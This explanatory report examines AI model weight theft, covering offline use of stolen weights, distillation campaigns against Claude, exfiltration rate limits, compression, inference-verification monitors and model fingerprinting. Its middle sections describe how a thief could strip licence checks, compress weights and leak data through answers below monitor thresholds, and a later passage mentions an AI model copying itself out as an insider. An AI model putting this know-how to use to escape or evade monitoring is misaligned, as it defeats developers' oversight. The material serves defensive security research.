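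Suppose p is 1 in 100,000. A thief who presents forgeries 300,000 times, roughly the number of internet addresses affected in the DigiNotar attack, has about a 95% chance of being discovered. A thief who presents six has about a 1 in 17,000 chance. The chance reaches one half at about 69,000 presentations. At 10,000 uses a year, which RAND thought an attacker with forged credentials could easily manage, the chance is about 9.5% a year.

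The formula assumes that every presentation has the same chance of being noticed, whether or not earlier ones were noticed. But victims often use the same software, which either checks for a problem or doesn't. Suppose there is an even chance that a shared weakness stops all the victims from noticing anything, and that otherwise each presentation has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being noticed. The average chance per presentation is still 1 in 100,000, but after 300,000 presentations the chance of discovery is only about 50%, because half the time the misuse would never be noticed.

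Jabber.ru was close to that second situation. The attacker intercepted every connection on the port for at least 90 days, apparently without anyone noticing, because the chat programs accepted a valid certificate every time. When the certificate expired, everyone who connected was suddenly more likely to discover the interception. Similarly, in the DigiNotar attack, Chrome was certain to show victims a warning, while most other browsers were certain not to.

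CT improves a defender's chances in a way the formula leaves out, because a monitor can find a forger's single log entry whether the forger attacks six people or 300,000. Attacking fewer people makes it less likely that a victim will notice something odd, but it doesn't hide the entry from an owner who checks the log. If a thief only decrypts recordings, n is zero, and the chance of discovery through use is also zero, however alert everyone else is.

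### Three conditions for noticing misuse

The cases suggest that the misuse of a key becomes visible when three conditions hold:

1. **A relying party sees it.** The thief has to present something to software that somebody else controls. Forward secrecy helps because it forces a thief who wants to read messages to take part in the connection.
2. **A record is kept.** The relying party, the CA or a public log has to keep evidence of what the thief presented. In 2011 a Chrome user supplied the record himself by posting the certificate's details on a forum.
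3. **Someone looks.** A person, or software that alerts a person, has to examine the record and know what should be there.

It is most serious for defenders if the first condition fails, because there is nothing to record. If the second fails, the victim's device may have received a forgery, but nobody can examine it later. If only the third fails, discovery may only be delayed. The logs still contained the forged certificates for jabber.ru when the administrator searched them, so investigators could date the first certificate to April. Private records may not last that long, as Microsoft found when it tried to explain the theft of its signing key.

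## Why does running stolen weights send no signal to their developer?

Running a model is arithmetic on files, so a thief who has the files can run it entirely on private computers. The thief does not have to send anything to a browser, a service or any other software that somebody else controls, whereas misuse of a key can be noticed only if something reaches such software. A developer can see the questions when a rival copies a model's abilities through the developer's paid service. In 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, counted more than 151 million exchanges in one such campaign.

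### From a file to an answer

Take an invented model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and suppose each takes up one byte. The files come to 1 terabyte (TB), which fits on a single drive. A thief could run the model on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory. To answer a question, the server goes through these steps:

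1. The serving software, the program that runs the model, reads the weights from the drive and copies an eighth of them, 125 GB, into each chip's memory. At 10 GB a second this takes 100 seconds. The weights then stay in memory for later questions.
2. The software splits the question into word fragments and looks up the number for each one in a vocabulary file that belongs to the model.
3. The chips calculate the answer one fragment at a time. Each chip does its share of the arithmetic and passes partial results to the other seven over connections inside the server.
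4. When the model produces a marker for the end of the answer, the software turns the numbers back into words and displays them.

The thief could unplug the server from the internet before the first step and get the same answer. No step requires an outside certificate or login token. If the thief's colleagues want to use the model from browsers on an internal network, they can set up a private CA, and browsers don't require its certificates to appear in the public logs.

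Developers themselves plan to work offline. The draft security standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes a network that has no outside connections but still supports training and the developer's internal use of its models. Inference runs in an even more isolated part of that network.

Some customers already pay to keep their use of a model private from its developer. The Chinese developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, earns money both from a cloud service and from systems inside clients' own data centres, according to Bansal (2026), in a research note for S&P Global. Many customers for the in-house systems don't want to send sensitive data to another company's cloud. Zhipu's engineers install the weights and serving software on the servers of, say, a bank or government agency, tune the model for the customer's data and hand it over, according to *AI Economics in the East*, from the investor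 newsletter MBI Deep Dives. After that, the customer's questions go to its own servers and not to Zhipu's.

### The hardware

The eight chips have 1,128 GB of memory in total, which leaves 128 GB once the weights are loaded. The server needs that space to store intermediate results for each fragment of text in a conversation, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. If these results take up half a megabyte per fragment and the software reserves 28 GB for other work, the remaining 100 GB holds 200,000 fragments, or about 150,000 words, shared among everyone using the model at once. That is enough for two people to each work with a short novel, while a third would have to wait.

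Adding a second server brings the total memory to 2,256 GB. After the weights and 56 GB for other work, 1,200 GB remains, enough for 2.4 million fragments, 12 times as many as one server can hold. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, with 288 GB each, have slightly more memory than both older servers combined. The thief could also round the weights to half a byte each, which would shrink the files to 500 GB with some loss of accuracy.

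Speed depends largely on how fast the chips can read their own memory. An H200 reads up to 4.8 TB a second, so eight read up to 38.4 TB. If the model uses all its weights for every fragment, one server can write at most 38 fragments, or about 28 words, a second in a single conversation. Real systems are slower than this, but many large models use only some of their weights for each fragment, which makes them faster.

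At full load, an eight-chip H200 server draws about 10.2 kilowatts, as much as three or four electric kettles. Running it non-stop for a year takes about 89,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $9,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, excluding cooling. A university or a medium-sized company could add that to its electricity bill without anyone asking why. Much larger-scale use needs more equipment and may leave signs that outsiders can detect.

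### What else the thief may need

The thief needs serving software that fits the model, in addition to the computing power and model architecture that RAND named. Free programs such as vLLM run many published models, but an unpublished model may contain layers they don't support, in which case engineers have to write the missing parts. If the developer prepared the weights for a different make of chip than the thief's, the engineers also have to convert them. The thief needs the right vocabulary file too, because the wrong one would feed the wrong numbers into the model and produce gibberish.

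Zhipu's customers get this help from Zhipu, but a thief has to run the model without the people who built it. That could stop an amateur and slow down a professional, but a well-funded state can hire engineers or steal the software in the same break-in. Thiergart and colleagues list AI research and software among the assets a developer should protect alongside the weights.

The engineers can also test their work in private. They can tell they have pieced the model together correctly when it writes sensible text, and until then they can try again as often as they like. A forger finds it harder to test in secret. When DigiNotar's intruder checked whether a forged Yahoo certificate still worked, the check left a query in the CA's own records.

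### Why a licence check would not help

Much commercial software "phones home" when it starts, meaning that it contacts its maker's server and will not run unless the server confirms a valid licence. A developer could add a similar check to the software that serves its model. If someone then started a copy elsewhere, the request would show the developer that the copy existed and roughly where it was.

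A check that asks the developer for permission to run the model is in the software, not in the weights. Weights are data and do nothing until a program reads them, so whoever controls that program can leave the check out. A thief who writes new serving software, or downloads a free program, never has the check. A thief who has stolen the developer's own software can delete the lines that send the request, or change them so that the answer is always yes. Disconnecting the computer from the internet also stops the request, and if the software then won't start, the thief's engineers know there is something to remove.

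A careless thief might still get caught. Pickle, a common format for saving data in the programming language Python, lets a file contain commands that run when a program opens it. A developer could hide a request to its own server in such a file, and a thief who opened it on a computer connected to the internet would reveal the copy. A careful thief would avoid this by first opening the file on an isolated machine and saving the weights in a format that holds only data, such as safetensors.

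A developer could also try training the model to send a message whenever its instructions suggest that it is running somewhere unfamiliar. But the model only produces text. It can send a message only if the software around it acts on that text, and the thief controls that software too. The method could work against someone who gave a stolen model free access to the internet, but not against someone who used it offline to analyse documents.

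Checks inside a chip are much harder to remove. Thiergart and colleagues want the chips that handle a developer's most sensitive weights to run only code with an approved digital signature, and to decrypt the weights only inside the chip. A thief who copied the encrypted files without the key could not run them. But these checks would be on the developer's chips, so a thief who obtained the decrypted weights could run them on other chips that don't check for the developer's signature. The draft standard also identifies gaps in what developers can buy today. For instance, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for some of this protection, and commercial chips aren't designed to resist physical attacks.

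The main practical difference from a forged certificate is that any check on stolen weights runs on the thief's own computer, where the thief can edit it. The software that checks a certificate runs on the victim's computer, so a forger can't simply edit it.

### Copying a model through its developer's own service

A rival can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. The rival sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The original model stays on its developer's servers or those of a cloud partner, so every question arrives there along with an account, an internet address and a time.

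Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described campaigns by three Chinese developers, who had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax had over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

A single question rarely revealed a campaign. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which many ordinary customers might do. It became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts to companies through internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and reports from industry partners. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Details attached to Moonshot's requests matched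 the public profiles of its senior staff.

Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic would not have known any of this if MiniMax had been running a stolen copy of Claude.

Larger campaigns followed. In June, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported on a letter in which Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April. Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave the following figures, all of them minimums for exchanges:

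| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | More than 3,500 on the busiest days |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

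At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or around 850 per account. The two totals for Alibaba cover different periods, so the increase could come from later traffic, earlier traffic that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba only afterwards, or both.

The US government and OpenAI have made similar accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the advisory, they have taken billions of tokens (word fragments) from several US companies' models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Mahmood's written testimony to the House Select Committee on China describes a memo that OpenAI sent the committee in February about distillation by DeepSeek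 and others. Just Security, a law and policy site, quotes OpenAI as telling the committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect the outputs of OpenAI's models automatically and used other companies' routing services to hide their access.

Chinese commentators dispute the accusations. Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*) that the accusations reflected American anxiety about losing technological dominance and that distillation is common throughout the industry. These arguments concern Anthropic's motives and whether distillation is wrong, not whether Anthropic received the questions. Outsiders can't easily check the counts because the logs belong to Anthropic.

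### How much the logs reveal, and what they miss

Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude, so its logs included questions from people who didn't know they were using Claude. One Moonshot user, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, supplied data from hundreds of cameras and asked whether a person under surveillance in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. A DeepSeek user who worked with data from a Russian defence agency exposed valid credentials for a government database. If the two companies had run stolen copies of Claude on their own servers, Anthropic would never have received these requests.

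A developer that sees the traffic can also interfere with it, in ways that don't affect a thief who has the weights. Anthropic closes accounts, blocks suspicious requests and asks some users to prove their identity. The NSA, CISA and the FBI suggest that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training material. These measures don't always work. When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba soon moved its traffic to a second group. But Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, after safeguards spoiled its attempts.

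Distillers can still hide some of their activity. Many send their requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which mix these with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If a reseller uses a stolen account key, the requests appear to come from the key's real owner. The three US agencies therefore advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also advise developers to compare records with cloud companies and one another, since a campaign spread over several providers may look small to each.

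According to Anthropic, SenseTime avoided sending many of the questions itself by buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those conversations had passed through Anthropic's servers as ordinary requests from ordinary users, and the sale happened elsewhere. Training also happens elsewhere, so even a developer that records every question a distiller asks doesn't see the distiller's computers turning the answers into a new model.

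### Can a thief benefit without being noticed?

A thief who runs a stolen model in private gains nothing from it until someone uses its output. The thief has to sell a product or service to make a great deal of money, and an army has to act on the output to win a war. If large benefits always require visible acts like these, the lack of a signal from the computer matters less than it seems to, because the developer or its government can watch for the acts instead.

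Some uses of a stolen model can be seen by others. If a company sells access to the model, anyone can examine its answers, including the original developer. A criminal who uses it to break into hundreds of companies leaves evidence on their networks, though that evidence may identify the criminal but not the model.

Inferring the use of a stolen model from its effects works less well where the model helps people to learn or decide something. An intelligence agency could use a stolen model to translate and summarise intercepted messages and pick out the few an officer should read. If the government then changed its position in a negotiation, the other side would see the change but would have little reason to suspect a stolen model, because the agency could have found the messages with more analysts or a model of its own.

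AI research is probably the most valuable of these private uses. This use most concerns Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft standard cites OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028. Anthropic found rivals already using Claude for AI research as well as distillation. Alibaba used it to research model architecture, Zhipu to score and filter training data, and SenseTime to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic knows about this work only because the companies did it through its service.

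A thief could also carry out distillation in private by having the stolen model answer the questions. If the two servers in the earlier example together completed one exchange a second, they would need almost five years to match the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. With 38 such servers, the thief could do it in the same three months, using about 400 kilowatts. A locked room can't easily supply that much power, but large AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, so a big developer could fit the work into one it already runs.

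The thief might eventually release the improved model, but others would see only that it was better, not why. A developer that suddenly catches up may have had a good idea, bought more chips, hired well, distilled a rival's model or stolen one. Anthropic argues that outsiders have already misjudged the cause of such progress in the case of distillation, by taking Chinese developers' rapid advances as proof that US limits on chip exports don't work. Anthropic supports those limits and so has an interest in the argument, but it could point to its logs as evidence of distillation. After an unnoticed theft, the developer would have only its rival's progress as evidence.

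## Can a developer notice the copying itself?

A developer has a good chance of noticing the copying if the thief moves the weights off the servers quickly, because the files are very large and the transfer produces a burst of traffic that software can flag or block. A patient thief might send the data out slowly, hidden among the answers that the servers send to customers. Researchers have begun to test ways of detecting that too, but their methods would miss someone who carries out a drive or copies the weights from a partner's data centre.

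### Access, transfers and totals

A developer can record every time a person or program opens the weight files. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it protected its weights with more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One control requires two people to authorise access to the weights. If the log shows access that nobody approved, staff can investigate the mismatch. DigiNotar had a similar mismatch when it found certificates that were not in its own records.

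The servers that answer customers' questions already hold the weights in memory, so an intruder who takes over one may not need to open the weight files in any unusual way to copy them.

A thief who copies the weights still has to get them out of the developer's systems. Anthropic therefore also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and its software can block traffic that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. In 2025 it called these limits preliminary and expected eventually to set them so low that a thief would find it very difficult to finish taking the weights before someone noticed. Introducing the limits also required Anthropic to work out what data normally leaves its systems. The US State Department needed the same kind of knowledge about its mailboxes before it could spot the forged Microsoft tokens.

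The developer also has to add up the traffic from all its servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a theft in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 1 TB model, that is 100 MB per server, which might not set off an alarm on any single server, but the total traffic would still be 1 TB higher.

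### How long a copy takes

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, a thief would need 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to copy it, so staff would have three months to notice. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, the same copy takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If it starts at midnight, it is over before most staff arrive in the morning, so only an automatic block would stop it.

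Three months may not be long enough for a developer to notice the copying. The SolarWinds intruders had undetected access for about 14 months, long enough to copy 1 TB four times at the slower speed.

A developer can't keep lowering the limit on outgoing data, because it also has to send answers to customers. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. A limit of 1 megabit per second would be enough for 360,000 such users if their requests were spread evenly over the day. A service with 100 million users would need about 280 megabits per second and send out 3 TB a day, three times the size of the model. Half an hour of video uses as much data as a day's text for 37,500 users.

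The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues avoids this problem by applying its physical limit only to the isolated network that holds the weights. An intruder can't remove this limit by taking over software. Programs inside the network reduce the data that has to leave, for example by combining results or removing the model's working notes from its answers. Anything too big for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives, which might make it impractical to train one model at several sites.

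The draft standard also calls for monitoring traffic volumes and patterns and checking for hidden data, as backups to the limit. The draft acknowledges that the limit can prevent a theft only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary.

### Smaller copies

The figure of 93 days applies only if the thief sends out every byte. Developers often shrink weights to a half or a quarter of their original size to run a model more cheaply, but they need the smaller version to work efficiently straight away. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and pay to repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues found that this allows much stronger compression.

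The paper's main test cut a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. The paper describes this as 16-fold compression, but 16 divided by 1.15 is nearly 14. After a repair that used about one seven-thousandth as much text as the original training, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. Random weights given the same repair scored barely better than guessing, so the compressed copy had preserved most of the model's knowledge.

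The result was much worse for a model with 7 billion parameters. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% after it was compressed about tenfold. Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much repair training, so it isn't clear whether the model was harder to compress or just needed more repair. They also suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters might compress 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the restored weights matched the originals and did not test whether the restored model still worked.

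Nobody has published such a test on a leading developer's model, but a cautious developer would plan for at least a tenfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would cut the 93 days to just over nine. If the developer had a 0.1% chance of detecting the thief each day, as Brown and colleagues assume, the overall chance would fall from about 9% to less than 1%. Their calculation doesn't account for the possibility that a busier thief is easier to notice, or for the computing power needed to compress the weights on the developer's own servers, which might attract attention.

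Developers could lower the limit, but to make the compressed copy take five years, they would have to let out only about 5,000 bits per second, or roughly 100 words per second. An isolated research network might manage with that, but a public service could not. Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to make its weights harder to compress. This would lengthen the nine days of copying by only 3–10%, or less than a day.

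### Recomputing the answers

Answers to customers have to leave the developer's servers, but the developer can at least check that they are the answers the model should have given. This check, called inference verification, works because the apparent randomness in a model's answers is repeatable.

Suppose a model gives "red" a 50% probability of being the next word, "blue" 30% and "green" 20%. One common method assigns each word a matching range between 0 and 1, so "red" covers 0 to 0.5, "blue" 0.5 to 0.8 and "green" the rest. The software then generates a number from a seed, a starting value that it can record. If the number is 0.62, the next word has to be "blue", and anyone with the same model, question and seed will get the same result. If a server sends "green" instead, it has made an error or someone else controls it.

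Rinberg and colleagues propose the following system:

1. A gateway between the servers and the customers logs each question, answer and seed.
2. The system picks a random sample of these records, in a way that an intruder on the servers can't predict.
3. An isolated machine with a trusted copy of the model recomputes which word fragment should have come next at each point. It can check a finished answer in one pass, which is usually several times faster than writing it.
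4. The machine scores any mismatches, and security staff investigate the serious ones.

Honest servers also produce mismatches, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently. If the seed had given 0.4999, one machine might have placed it in red and another in blue. The verifier therefore treats a mismatch near such a boundary as much less suspicious than one far from it.

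The sample can be small. If an intruder alters 1% of answers, checking 100,000 will turn up about 1,000 altered ones. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day in 2-kilobyte answers sends 500 million answers a day, so those 100,000 would be only about 0.02% of them.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four openly available models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that a thief trying to avoid detection could hide stolen data in less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity. That would slow a theft at least 200-fold. In their example, a 1 TB model that could otherwise leak in about a day would take more than 200 days, by which time it might be out of date. The 0.5% is an upper limit, and they expect real thieves to get out much less.

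The paper's summary gives a false-alarm rate below 1% for this result, and its introduction gives 0.01%. If the rate applies to each word fragment, a verifier that checks a million fragments a day would raise up to 10,000 false alarms at 1% and 100 at 0.01%. A small security team could perhaps look into 100 a day.

Tenfold compression would undo part of this gain, cutting the 200 days to 20. The table combines the effects of verification and compression with the two outbound limits. The last two columns assume that all outgoing data consists of answers subject to verification, and that the thief can use 0.5% of it. Nobody has tested the combination, so the figures are only a rough guide.

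| Outbound limit | Full 1 TB copy | Compressed tenfold | Full copy, with verification | Compressed copy, with verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 19 days | 1.9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days | 51 years | 5 years |

### Adding up weak evidence

One mismatch proves little, and Rinberg and colleagues left developers to decide how many should trigger an alarm. A monitor that tests each answer separately, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm within 250 answers.

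Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a running score instead. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the score starts at 1, and a certain kind of mismatch occurs in 10% of honest answers. The monitor multiplies the score by 2.8 after each answer with the mismatch and by 0.8 after each answer without it. For an honest server the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score doesn't rise on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that an honest server's score ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. If an intruder raises the mismatch rate to 30%, the score will typically pass 200 after about 35 answers.

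The real monitor tracks seven such scores, for mismatches that are increasingly hard to explain by rounding, and adjusts the multipliers as it runs. It raises an alarm when the average of the scores reaches 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add 0.5% for the risk that they measured the honest rates wrongly, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. The monitor has to grade mismatches because 41–87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one.

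The monitor never raised a false alarm in tests on four models with up to about 32 billion parameters. Each test used 1,000 simulated sequences of 250 answers. When the intruder did not know the seeds, the monitor detected every attack, typically after 6 to 14 answers.

An intruder who knows the seeds can make the altered answers look more like honest ones. At the highest leakage rate tested for such an intruder, the monitor still caught every attack on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-32B. It caught only 1.7% of attacks on OLMoE-1B-7B and none on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where honest mismatches were more common and made the altered answers harder to pick out. Rinberg and colleagues' 200-fold figure also comes from Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the two results are compatible because that figure allows for a slow leak that nobody detects.

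The undetected leak on Qwen3-30B-A3B carried about 0.03 bits per word fragment. At that rate, a service sending out 1 TB of text a day would take more than three years to leak a 1 TB model, even if the thief received every answer. A copy compressed tenfold would take about four months. But a 256-bit signing key would fit into 17 answers of 500 fragments each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect such small secrets.

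For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also built an alarm from Rinberg and colleagues' system for classifying fragments. It went off at the first fragment the system labeled "dangerous", which happened in nearly every honest sequence, and it missed every attack by an intruder who lacked the seeds. But Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose that alarm rule, so its failure doesn't show that the underlying scores are useless. Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both papers.

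The 1% guarantee depends on calibrating the monitor while the developer knows the servers are clean. If an intruder is already leaking data then, the monitor will treat the leak as normal. The developer also has to recalibrate after changing the hardware, software or model, and perhaps when customers start asking different kinds of questions.

### Thefts that these methods miss

Inference verification examines only the answers that leave through the gateway. An employee with permission to handle the weights could copy them by another route. A rule requiring two people to approve access makes this harder, but it fails if both take part in the theft or one deceives the other.

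The draft SL5 standard sorts staff into five levels, with stricter vetting and closer monitoring for those nearer the weights. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. They also count an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but the draft has no measures designed specifically for that threat.

Carrying a drive out of the building bypasses every network limit. Rinberg and colleagues exclude physical theft from their analysis. The SL5 draft requires people to work in pairs in the most sensitive areas, and calls for chips that detect tampering and, if necessary, erase their data.

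Some copies of the weights are on other companies' premises. A developer that runs its model in a cloud partner's data centre depends on the partner's staff and logs to notice a theft there. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage has to cover espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The version of Anthropic's policy quoted in the post included corporate espionage but excluded sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. Zhipu has even less control over the copies it installs on customers' servers.

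Logs are only useful if they survive, and missing records hampered the investigations at both DigiNotar and Microsoft. Rinberg and colleagues assume a log that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. Certificate Transparency relies on outsiders to detect alterations, but outsiders don't read a developer's private logs. The developer therefore needs to keep a copy on a system that an intruder on the main network can't reach.

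The verifier needs the same protection, because an intruder who controls it can make it approve everything. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping it almost entirely disconnected from other systems. If that is too expensive, they suggest running it on a version of the code from before the break-in, but the developer would then need to know roughly when the break-in happened.

### What developers have promised

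Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that the company had built a prototype inference verification system, which runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began to attach digital signatures to all the word fragments that pass between its internal systems. The signatures have so far revealed one very rare, harmless fault.

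The company is also working on isolated networks like those in the SL5 draft. In May it doubted they were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built trial versions to measure how much they would slow its staff, and it planned to run inference in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the physical security they would need.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also plans central logs of all critical AI development work. AI systems would search these logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including other AI systems. The roadmap's target date is 1 January 2027, but Anthropic describes its roadmap targets as public goals against which it will grade itself, not hard commitments.

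OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by several people and detailed logs among its protections for unreleased weights. The company later added stricter controls while developing its Astra model, because it could not rule out that the model's hacking skills had reached the level it calls "Critical". According to OpenAI, these controls included stronger encryption for weights and more monitoring.

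In the framework, OpenAI discusses AI safety incidents in general and expects that the first report may come from its own monitoring or from an employee, a user, a regulator or the press.

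## Can weights be marked so that a stolen copy is recognised?

A developer that doesn't notice its weights being copied may still be able to recognise its model later. Researchers have tested four methods: training the model to give secret answers, recording mistakes it already makes, hiding a pattern in the text it writes, and comparing its weights with those of a suspect model. Several work well on small models once the developer has a suspect model to check. But the developer needs that model's answers, text or files, and a thief who runs the model in private provides none of them.

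A fingerprint is a distinctive behaviour or property that others can use to recognise a model or a copy of it. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer places in a model's outputs or weights.

### Secret prompts

A developer can train its model to give particular answers to a few secret questions, then put those questions to a suspect model. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, describe a method of this kind from Microsoft, which they revised for a 2026 conference:

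1. The developer chooses ten questions, which can be strings of random word fragments or sensible but rare questions. It also draws up a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
2. For each question, software computes a hash of that question, the other nine and the answer list. The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, picks the answer.
3. The developer trains the model to give those answers. It mixes in ordinary questions so that the model's other behaviour changes little, and many style instructions so that the secret answers still appear if a thief tells the model to talk like a pirate.
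4. The developer puts the ten questions to a suspect model and counts two matching answers as a detection.

The four models in the test had up to 13 billion parameters. After training, they gave the secret answers with a probability of at least 93.8%, up from less than 1 in 1,000. Using the rounder figures of 90% and 1 in 1,000, Russinovich and colleagues calculated a detection rate above 99.99% and a false-positive rate of about 4.5 in 100,000. They did not measure either rate on many models.

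SimPrint, a newer method described in *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026), encodes the owner's name in a model's answers to 192 ordinary questions, each with two sensible answers. It turns an eight-character name into 64 bits and uses an error-correcting code to spread them over the answers. The developer can still read the name if up to a third of the code's 24 blocks are wrong. The method recognised all three marked models and rejected all three unmarked ones, but three unmarked models are far too few to establish a low false-positive rate.

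### How often would an unrelated model match?

Suppose a developer uses ten secret prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching each one. There are 45 ways to choose which eight prompts match, so the chance of exactly eight matches is 45 × 0.01⁸ × 0.99². Adding the much smaller chances of nine and ten matches gives a chance of about 4 in 10¹⁵ for at least eight matches.

A threshold of eight protects innocent companies, but it also makes a real copy easier to miss if further training has weakened the marks:

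| Matches required | Unrelated model, 1% chance per prompt | Stolen copy, 90% chance per prompt | Stolen copy, 50% chance per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.4% | Over 99.99% | 99% |
| 4 of 10 | 2 in a million | Over 99.99% | 83% |
| 8 of 10 | 4 in 10¹⁵ | 93% | 5% |

These figures assume that the matches are independent, meaning that one match doesn't make another more likely. This may not be true of real models, for example because two developers trained on the same web pages. If even one unrelated model in a million matched every prompt because of a shared quirk, the false-positive rate for eight matches would be at least one in a million, more than 200 million times the calculated figure. Using a hash to pick the answers helps, because a model that often says "Sure" will match few of them.

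A developer that proves its case in public reveals its prompts, and other thieves can then block them. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore assumed that each prompt works only once, and fitted 24,576 of them into a model with 8 billion parameters without much harm to its test scores. They chose plausible but uncommon answers because these disturb the model less. An unrelated model is also more likely to give such answers, so their formula allows for a chance of up to one in three per prompt. If a test uses 100 prompts and requires more than 60 matches, the formula puts the chance of mistaking an unrelated model for a copy at no more than about 7 in 10 million, again assuming that matches on different prompts are independent.

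### Natural fingerprints

A developer can instead look for quirks that its model already has. This requires no special training, so it can work even if the theft happened before the developer thought of marking the model. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use characteristic mistakes:

1. The developer puts 3,000 multiple-choice questions to its own model, repeating each one with the options in a different order.
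2. It keeps questions to which the model confidently gives the same wrong answer whatever the order, and to which an unrelated model rarely gives that answer.
3. It records the best 40 questions and the model's answers to them.
4. It puts the 40 questions to the suspect, again changing the order of the options, and calculates how often the answers match.

In one example, a further-trained version of Qwen-2.5-7B, an openly available model, gave the same answer as the original to 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which the same company trained separately, matched the original on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options.

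The main test covered 56 public models and 770 pairs, of which 98 were related. Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. Four older methods detected only 7–19%, partly because some models received prompts in chat formats and others in plain text. When every model received plain text, the best older method detected 81.6% and Stemma detected 89.8%.

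A 1% false-positive rate is low for testing one suspect but high for searching many models. If a developer tested 1,001 models and one was stolen, it would have an 88% chance of detecting the real copy but could expect about ten false matches, so any given match would probably be false. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a Stemma score as the only basis for an accusation. They also didn't test suspect models whose answers had been deliberately changed to evade the method.

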